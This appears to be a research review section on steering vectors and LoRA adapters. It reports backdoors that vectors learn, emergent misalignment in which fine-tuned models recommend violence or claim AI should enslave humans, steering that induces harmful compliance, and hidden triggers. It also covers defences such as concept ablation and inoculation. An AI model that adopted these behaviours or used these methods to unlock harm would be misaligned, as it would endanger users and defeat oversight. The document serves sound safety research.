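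Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents a concept such as caution and uses it in many tasks, so pushing the model towards that concept changes all of them. For the LoRA trained on safe choices, the words most aligned with the extracted vector included "cautious" and "lowering". These broad effects can also be harmful, as in emergent misalignment, where training a model on bad examples from a narrow task makes it misbehave more widely.

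The vector that training finds is not unique. On the functions task, vectors trained from different random starting values had low cosine similarity with one another and with the obvious candidate, the activation for the real function minus the activation for its made-up name.

More capacity sometimes made generalisation worse. LoRAs on all layers scored close to zero on the locations and functions tests, while a LoRA on one well-chosen layer generalised. Wang and colleagues think the one-layer LoRA probably avoided overfitting. This directly supports the hypothesis that a smaller method generalises better, but the result comes from one model, and the researchers compared layers by their test results.

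On the backdoor task, both the LoRA and the vector learned to make risky choices only after the trigger, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. But neither made the model report its backdoor, and both did worse than the original model on the self-report test.

The researchers added the vector to the last token whether or not the trigger was present, yet it still learned the backdoor. The vector probably changes which earlier tokens the last token attends to, so that if the trigger is among them, the last token picks up information that leads to a risky choice. The backdoor stopped working when the researchers restored the original model's attention queries, which determine what a token attends to.

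### One vector per layer, trained by reinforcement learning

Solving mathematics problems seems to require more than adding the same vector to a model's activations every time. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) tested this by freezing all the weights of seven models and using reinforcement learning to train one vector for each layer's output. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, a program checked the answers, and training made the solutions with above-average rewards more likely.

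For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the vectors contain 131,072 numbers in total, about 0.0016 per cent of the model's parameters. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Vectors only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
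| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

The vectors came within about one point of full training on six models. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, they recovered only about 70 per cent of the gain. All the training and test problems were mathematical, so the match may not hold for other subjects.

Much of the gain seems to come from abilities the models already had. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap to full training, mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of a solution. Starting every solution with "To", without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Adding one word can't teach the model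 mathematics, so the untrained model could evidently already solve many problems that it had failed because of how it began.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. When the models sampled their answers at random, as in training, no single layer's vector did as well as vectors on every layer.

The vectors also transferred unevenly between related models. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 55 per cent as much from the base model's vectors as from its own, but vectors from the mathematics version made it less accurate. Steering vectors, like probes, therefore need to be retested after every model update.

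### How a constant vector can help with different prompts

Constant vectors can account for most of what reinforcement learning adds to an image model's ability to draw the words a user asks for, even though the model has to produce something different for every prompt. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, studied six image models and two video models that others had improved by reinforcement learning. These models turn random noise into an image or video over many steps. For each, they froze the original model and fitted vectors that made its predictions match those of the improved model.

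The vectors varied between layers and between early and late steps, but were the same for every prompt. On the image model SD3.5-M, they had 288,768 parameters in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA they imitated. The table gives the percentage of the reinforcement-learning gain the vectors recovered on six of the eight models. It also shows the result of averaging the changes in activations, a method that resembles difference-in-means.

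| Model | What training improved | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, images | Rendering text | 21.5 | 94.4 |
| SD3.5-M, images | Placing the right objects | 12.2 | 95.9 |
| SD3.5-M, images | Appeal to human viewers | 61.0 | 90.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev, images | Appeal to human viewers | 64.7 | 90.0 |
| Wan2.1, video | Appeal and match to the prompt | 59.3 | 111.9 |
| Wan2.2, video | Visual reasoning | 60.8 | 89.8 |

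As in AxBench, fitting a vector to its effect on the output worked far better than averaging. Meral and colleagues also trained vectors on SD3.5-M directly with reinforcement learning, and these achieved 105 per cent of the LoRAs' gain for text and 104 per cent for appeal. The fitted vectors recovered 84 per cent of the gain on kinds of visual reasoning task that the original training left out, though the uncertainty ranged from 53 to 124 per cent.

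A constant vector can achieve the same reward as a LoRA that works differently inside, so these results do not show that the LoRAs themselves added constant vectors. When Meral and colleagues kept only the average of what the text-rendering LoRA added at each layer, they closed just 31 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions.

Attention explains how one vector can have different effects. Each image token divides its attention between the prompt's text and the rest of the image, and m is the share that goes to the text. The token has a query q, which the model compares with a key for every other token to decide where attention goes. If steering adds the same vector δ to all the text keys, and nothing else changes, the new share m′ satisfies

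m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) × exp(q·δ/√k)

where k is the number of entries in q. Take two image tokens that each give half their attention to the text, and suppose q·δ/√k is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. The first token's share rises to 0.73, and the second's falls to 0.27. The vector is constant, but its effect depends on the query, which the frozen model computes from the prompt and the image.

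Meral and colleagues tested this route by making image tokens in the steered SD3.5-M attend to the text keys and values of the unsteered model. Only about 20 per cent of the improvement in text rendering remained.

### Adapters of one size with different training objectives

How large an adapter needs to be may depend on the kind of training. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which builds each weight change from fixed random matrices and trains only the few numbers that set how much of each matrix to use. Layers can share these numbers, so an adapter for a whole model can have just one parameter.

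Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on school mathematics problems, using both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. Before this training, the model solved 76 per cent of the test problems.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning needed 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters as reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy. Morris and colleagues' explanation is that it trains the model to make every token of a written solution more probable, including wording unrelated to the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model only has to learn which attempts succeeded, which is at most four bits of information per problem when there are four attempts.

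The size of the gain from training 13 parameters depends on the baseline. Another table in the same paper, which takes its baseline from earlier work, gives accuracy on these problems as 88.2 per cent for the untrained model and 91.8 per cent for a 13-parameter version. The result on harder problems is more convincing. Across six benchmarks, training 196 parameters raised average accuracy from 40.3 to 53.2 per cent, compared with 55.2 per cent for full fine-tuning. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems.

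The training objective also affects how well adapters of the same rank do on unfamiliar data. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) trained rank-4 LoRAs to make document summaries more accurate. The method, TOPL, trains the LoRA to classify each summary token as faithful to the document or corrupted, then removes the classifier and uses the model with its LoRA to write summaries. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on 11 datasets from outside the training source. Factual accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and the last column shows how well the LoRA's matrix A separates faithful tokens from corrupted ones.

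| Training objective | Factual accuracy | AUROC of matrix A |
|---|---|---|
| Classify each token (TOPL) | 0.871 | 0.75 |
| Imitate good summaries | 0.853 | 0.63 |
| Prefer good summaries to bad ones | 0.847 | 0.63 |
| Classify each whole summary | 0.843 | 0.61 |

Each row of A acts as a detector that sets how strongly the model moves along the matching column of B. TOPL trains these detectors to tell good tokens from bad ones, which may be why its LoRA transferred better, but four methods are too few to establish that link. On Llama-3.1-8B, TOPL was only about level with the strongest alternative. On Qwen, even training with random labels improved on the original model, so part of the gain did not come from learning which tokens were faithful.

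### What a fixed vector leaves out

Vectors did worse than LoRA when the training examples contained something the model had never seen. Meral and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA to teach FLUX.1-dev to draw six fictional people from ten pictures of each. They then fitted steering vectors, and a smaller LoRA with the same number of parameters, to imitate the fine-tuned model. The vectors recovered 68 to 83 per cent of the gain in likeness, and the small LoRA 81 to 91 per cent. With the vectors, the model captured a person's general look but often drew someone else's face.

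The small LoRA and the vectors had the same number of parameters, so the LoRA's advantage must come from varying its effect with the input. It had no such advantage when the two methods imitated models trained by reinforcement learning. The difference was within the margin of error on five image models and one video model, and the vectors did better on Wan2.1.

Converting a LoRA directly into a vector also loses a lot. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) scale a LoRA by a factor s and measure how fast a layer's activations begin to change as s rises from zero. They average this rate over many prompts to get a steering vector. The vector is exact if activations change in proportion to s and at the same rate for every prompt. The error bound grows as activations depart from either condition.

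Kunda and colleagues trained LoRAs for three writing styles on three models and combined them in every possible combination. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed a requested style. Both rows show results for LoRAs combined by simple addition.

| Method | Elaborate analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors at one layer | 20.2 | 63.5 | 44.2 | 42.6 |
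| LoRAs at all layers | 74.2 | 94.3 | 66.1 | 78.2 |

A more elaborate way of combining the LoRAs raised the averages to 46.4 and 79.9 per cent. The vectors acted at one layer and the LoRAs at every layer, which probably explains part of the gap. Still, the gap was largest on analogies, where the model has to produce different content for each question, and much smaller on bullet points.

Some changes are impossible even for an edit that depends on the activation. In a two-dimensional example from Adila and colleagues, a layer receives a number x and outputs (x + F(x), 0), where F(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the second entry should instead be F(x), which is 1, 0 and 0 for x = 1, −1 and −2. Fine-tuning can achieve this by changing the weights that write F(x) into the output. A linear edit such as ReFT can use only the sum x + F(x), which is 2, −1 and −2 for these inputs.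 A straight line that is 0 at both −1 and −2 is 0 everywhere, so the edit cannot produce the 1 needed for the first input. A fixed vector also fails, because it adds the same number in all three cases.

A fixed vector therefore does nearly as well as LoRA when the model can already produce the behaviour and the frozen layers can adapt the vector's constant effect to each input. It must do worse when the examples contain more new information than the vector can hold, or when inputs need opposite changes and later layers cannot distinguish those inputs. A vector can probably reduce sycophancy nearly as well as LoRA, because chat models already write both frank and flattering replies, but it will not teach a model knowledge it lacks, such as the family law needed to advise on a divorce settlement.

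## Does restricting what can change prevent unwanted generalization?

Making an intervention smaller does little to keep its effects within one situation. A few steering vectors can make a model comply with many kinds of harmful requests, and lowering a LoRA's rank barely changes how far bad behaviour spreads. Choosing which direction training can use helps more, although the behaviour may still return when a prompt resembles the training data.

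### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained a security flaw that the user had not requested. The model then wrote insecure code on more than 80 per cent of new tasks. On a set of questions unrelated to code, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended violence, and others asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. For GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers after training was about 50 per cent.

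Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It did not occur after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example as teaching material. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the harmful intent implied by the examples causes it. Models with emergent misalignment usually still refuse openly harmful requests, unlike models fine-tuned to stop refusing.

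Even a rank-1 LoRA can produce unwanted generalization. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice using LoRAs of rank 1 and rank 32. With either one, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

### Misalignment from steering vectors

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding vectors to a model's activations could cause broad harm without changing its weights. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code with LoRA. They ran 6,000 coding requests, without answers, through the original and fine-tuned versions of each model and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. They then added three times the average difference to the original model's activations at two to four middle layers, while it read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens of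 its reply.

The table gives the percentage of replies that were both harmful and coherent on StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, two collections of harmful requests.

| Model | LoRA, StrongREJECT | Steering, StrongREJECT | LoRA, HEx-PHI | Steering, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.5 | 18.2 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.4 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.8 | 23.3 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
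| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7 | 57.5 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 1.9 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.6 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

The original models scored at most 4.3 per cent. Harmful replies from the steered models also contained less unrequested code than those from the fine-tuned models, so the vectors seem to have transferred more of the harmfulness than of the tendency to write code.

Cao and colleagues tripled the average change that fine-tuning had made, so the higher rates do not show that vectors are inherently more dangerous than LoRA. When they steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B at a strength of 1, only 0.3 per cent of replies were harmful and coherent. The rate rose to 37 per cent at 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, where the text was incoherent. The paper also reports both 23 and 34 per cent for what appear to be the same settings on that model, so small differences in the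 table mean little.

Emergent misalignment, as Betley and colleagues use the term, also differs somewhat from compliance with harmful requests. Rao and colleagues' models gave harmful answers to harmless questions but showed no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests.

The vectors copied a change that LoRA had already made, so they did not learn the behaviour from examples either. Cao and colleagues cite one earlier study in which vectors that steered a model towards vulnerable code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and another in which steering had limited effects outside its target domain.

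The effect depended heavily on which vector the researchers added. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code produced no harmful replies, although the fine-tuning itself had raised the rates to 9.9 and 15.0 per cent. Projecting the insecure-code vectors onto a one-dimensional subspace removed their effect, but projecting them onto a ten-dimensional subspace gave a rate of 13 per cent. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) similarly found that steering along a single direction strongly suppressed unrequested code in answers to non-coding questions but only weakly induced it. A direction may therefore be necessary for a behaviour without being enough to produce it.

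### Why a small change can spread widely

Limiting a behaviour to one context takes more information than producing it everywhere. To learn only the narrow insecure-code behaviour, a model must change how it responds to coding requests and nothing else. A fixed vector adds the same thing on every request, so its effect can differ between coding and other requests only if the frozen layers respond differently, as they did when a vector learned a backdoor. An edit such as h + (w·h + b)v can add nothing outside code, but training must then find w and b as well as v.

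Extra capacity makes a narrow change possible but doesn't make training favour it. If every example involves code, a model that only writes insecure code and one that harms users in every context may fit the examples equally well. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, suggests that models generalise broadly by default, possibly because a broad change is a more stable solution.

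Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how the spread depends on training settings. They trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject, then tested them on others. For each pair of subjects, results from different models and settings lay close to one line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) = a + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

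One way to interpret the slope β is to suppose that a model misbehaves whenever its propensity to misbehave, which is normally distributed with variance 1, is above zero. Φ⁻¹(rate) is then the average propensity. β is 1 if a change raises this average equally on both subjects, and 0.5 if the change has half as much effect on the new subject.

Capacity hardly affected the slope β. On Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes for unsafe advice differed by at most 0.13, both between LoRA and full fine-tuning and across strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. These limits reduced unwanted generalization mainly by weakening what the model learned about the training subject.

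The position of the trained layers mattered more. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself projects, the slope β was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. Suppose a model gives unsafe medical advice 50 per cent of the time and unsafe do-it-yourself advice 10 per cent of the time. If further training raises the medical rate to 90 per cent, the do-it-yourself rate will rise to 32 per cent if only the first three layers are trained and 21 per cent if only the last three are.

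Sycophancy spread almost completely no matter which layers changed. Models that learned it from legal questions were about as sycophantic when they gave financial or sports advice. Lines fitted without one of the models predicted that model's sycophancy well (median R² of 0.94) but predicted unsafe advice less well (0.67). An overseer could use such a line to estimate how far a behaviour will spread, but only after measuring that behaviour on both subjects in other models.

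### Blocking a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, prevents training from using chosen directions. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, describe the method. One version has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and record how its activations change.
2. Split these changes into principal components, read the texts that score highest and lowest on each, and select the components that represent an unwanted concept, such as crime or violence.
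3. Fine-tune the original model again, this time replacing each activation h with h − (u·h)u for every selected direction u, where u has length 1.
4. Stop making this replacement after training, and use the model as normal.

The replacement removes the part of h that lies along u. The training loss no longer depends on that part, so its gradient with respect to that part is zero. The model can use u again after step 4, but training has not adapted the weights to use it for the task.

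CAFT reduced misaligned answers after insecure-code training by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 in Mistral-Small-24B. Both models could still write insecure code. Training on fewer examples left more misalignment than CAFT for a given level of insecure code. Removing random components, or the largest ones, was also less effective than removing those the researchers had selected by reading.

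CAFT can remove a misleading cue even when it is present in every training example. In one task, a model had to choose a pronoun by grammar, but in the training data the correct pronoun always matched the stereotype of a profession. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder or principal components to find directions for gender and profession. On tasks of this kind, CAFT sometimes raised accuracy from near zero to near 100 per cent on examples where the cue was reversed. If all of an overseer's examples of sycophantic replies were long, the overseer could try the same method with a direction for length.

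CAFT depends on someone finding the right directions. It failed on a task that required separating two closely related kinds of grammar question. A model may also encode the unwanted concept along other directions, or learn a different unwanted generalization that nobody has blocked.

### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction instead of removing it. The direction is usually a persona vector, which is a difference-in-means vector for a character trait. To generate examples for computing the vector, the model answers questions, first with instructions to show the trait and then to show its opposite. A judge discards replies that do not follow the instructions.

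Suppose fitting the training examples requires a shift of t along this vector. If steering already supplies a shift of ε, the weights need to learn only t − ε, which remains when the overseer stops steering. With t = 3, the weights learn a shift of 1 if ε = 2, 0 if ε = 3, and −1 if ε = 4.

Inoculation prompting uses an instruction for the same purpose. The overseer begins each training example with a prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and leaves it out when using the model. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues found that prompts worked better if they drew out the trait more strongly before training.

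In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared these methods by training rank-64 LoRAs for Qwen2.5-7B on "evil" replies. A judge scored how evil the trained model's replies were, from 0 to 100. In another version of the data, every reply was in capital letters, a harmless habit that the defences should ideally let the model learn. The last column gives the percentage of capitals in the trained model's replies.

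| Defence during training | Evil, moderate data | Evil, extreme data | Capital letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 91.7 | 99.4 |
| Preventative steering | 1.3 | 33.3 | 50.8 |
| Inoculation, three prompts | 2.0 | 31.6 | 54.8 |

Grant and colleagues set the strengths of the two methods so that both would have a similar effect on the model's use of capital letters. Stronger settings prevented nearly all the evil replies but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. An overseer therefore has to check what else a defence prevents the model from learning.

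The vector's direction again mattered far more than its length. A random vector of the same length left 98 per cent of the evil score intact, and a sycophancy vector left 95 per cent. Steering along the evil vector could also reduce a trait the model already had, as the calculation with ε = 4 predicts. After more training on extreme data, an evil model scored 61 points lower with preventative steering than without it. Inoculation with three prompts lowered the score by only 0.7 points.

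Measurements of the gradient partly support the simple account. Training normally pushed activations towards the evil vector, and preventative steering reversed the push. But when Grant and colleagues removed that part of the gradient, preventative steering still gave some protection and inoculation prompting worked as well as before. Both methods must therefore have other effects.

### Inoculation with a separate adapter

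A prompt cannot draw out a behaviour that the model refuses to show or has not yet learned. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a LoRA instead. They train one LoRA on the unwanted trait alone, freeze it, and attach it while training a second LoRA on data with both wanted and unwanted traits. They then keep only the second LoRA.

In one test, the model trained on French text encoded with a cipher. The aim was for it to learn French but not the cipher. Inoculation adapters partly achieved this, even though the training data contained no unencoded French, while inoculation prompts did not stop the model from learning the cipher.

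Across nine tests, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but retained less of the wanted traits than prompts or preventative steering did. Versions that learned when to apply the frozen LoRA retained more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. CAFT did worse on average than these adapter methods, but the uncertainty was too large to rank them firmly. A random adapter of the same size gave about the same results as ordinary training.

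### Misbehaviour hidden behind a trigger

A model may pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of plain questions. The rate was 25 per cent when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python strings. With that prompt, the rate was still 22 per cent when only a fifth of the mixture was insecure code.

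Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code was more effective. It reduced the rate with the Python prompt to 0.41 per cent, still about ten times the rate without that prompt.

Inoculation prompts can become triggers for misalignment. After inoculation against insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under prompts as innocent as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In another test, training a model on replies it had written itself lowered misalignment under the inoculation prompt from about 22 to 12 per cent and removed it under harmless variants of the prompt, but this did not help every model.

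Activations can help an overseer find these triggers. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied inoculated Qwen models trained on harmful advice. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time without a system prompt and 48.1 per cent with the inoculation prompt. Other prompts tended to restore more misalignment the more similar their activations were to those from inoculated training examples, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.67 for similarity in the meaning of the text.

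Discarding an adapter removes the cue that the unwanted trait might depend on. Riché and colleagues tried prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. In three tests where inoculation prompts had created new triggers, they found none with the basic adapter. The adapter versions that kept more of the wanted traits had some weak or moderate triggers.

Better data can also weaken triggers. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) started with data in which only 5 per cent of examples showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They repeated these clean examples to fill a quarter of the training data and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. The remaining examples kept the inoculation prompt. Across six tests, this reduced the unwanted trait under prompts that did not ask for it and preserved more of the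 wanted trait. Repeating the same clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the varied prompts contributed to the improvement. Mistakenly treating examples that showed both traits as clean made the unwanted trait more common.

### How far the data decide

Training can make a model sycophantic even if none of the training examples are sycophantic. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to solve arithmetic problems and to confirm users' answers, which were always correct. The model then confirmed wrong answers too, including some about capital cities and medicine. The training data was consistent with both confirming only correct answers and confirming every answer.

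In another experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of good behaviour to try to keep it harmless elsewhere. Adding these examples to the training data helped only when they were given extra weight, and the model then learned less of the medical task. Penalizing departures from the original model's predictions on the same examples gave a better balance between learning the task and staying harmless elsewhere. Two methods that restricted LoRA's weight changes to particular subspaces did poorly.

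The same kind of penalty was the weakest method overall in Riché and colleagues' tests, where the wanted trait had to generalise. A penalty that holds behaviour constant outside the training task is useful when an overseer wants a narrow change. But if the overseer trains a model to be honest about essays and wants it to be honest in general, the penalty might stop it from becoming more honest about diets.

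Reply length can make a remedy look stronger than it is. In Rao and colleagues' first experiments, 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to cure emergent misalignment and protect the model against further bad training. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, more training on risky advice could misalign the model again.

Low capacity alone therefore does little to prevent unwanted generalization. A well-chosen direction can block much of the unwanted learning, but only if someone anticipates what the model might learn. The training examples also have to show where a behaviour should stop. For sycophancy, that means including disagreement with users who are wrong and agreement with users who are right, in several kinds of conversation. Testing should then cover prompts that resemble the training examples and prompts that do not.
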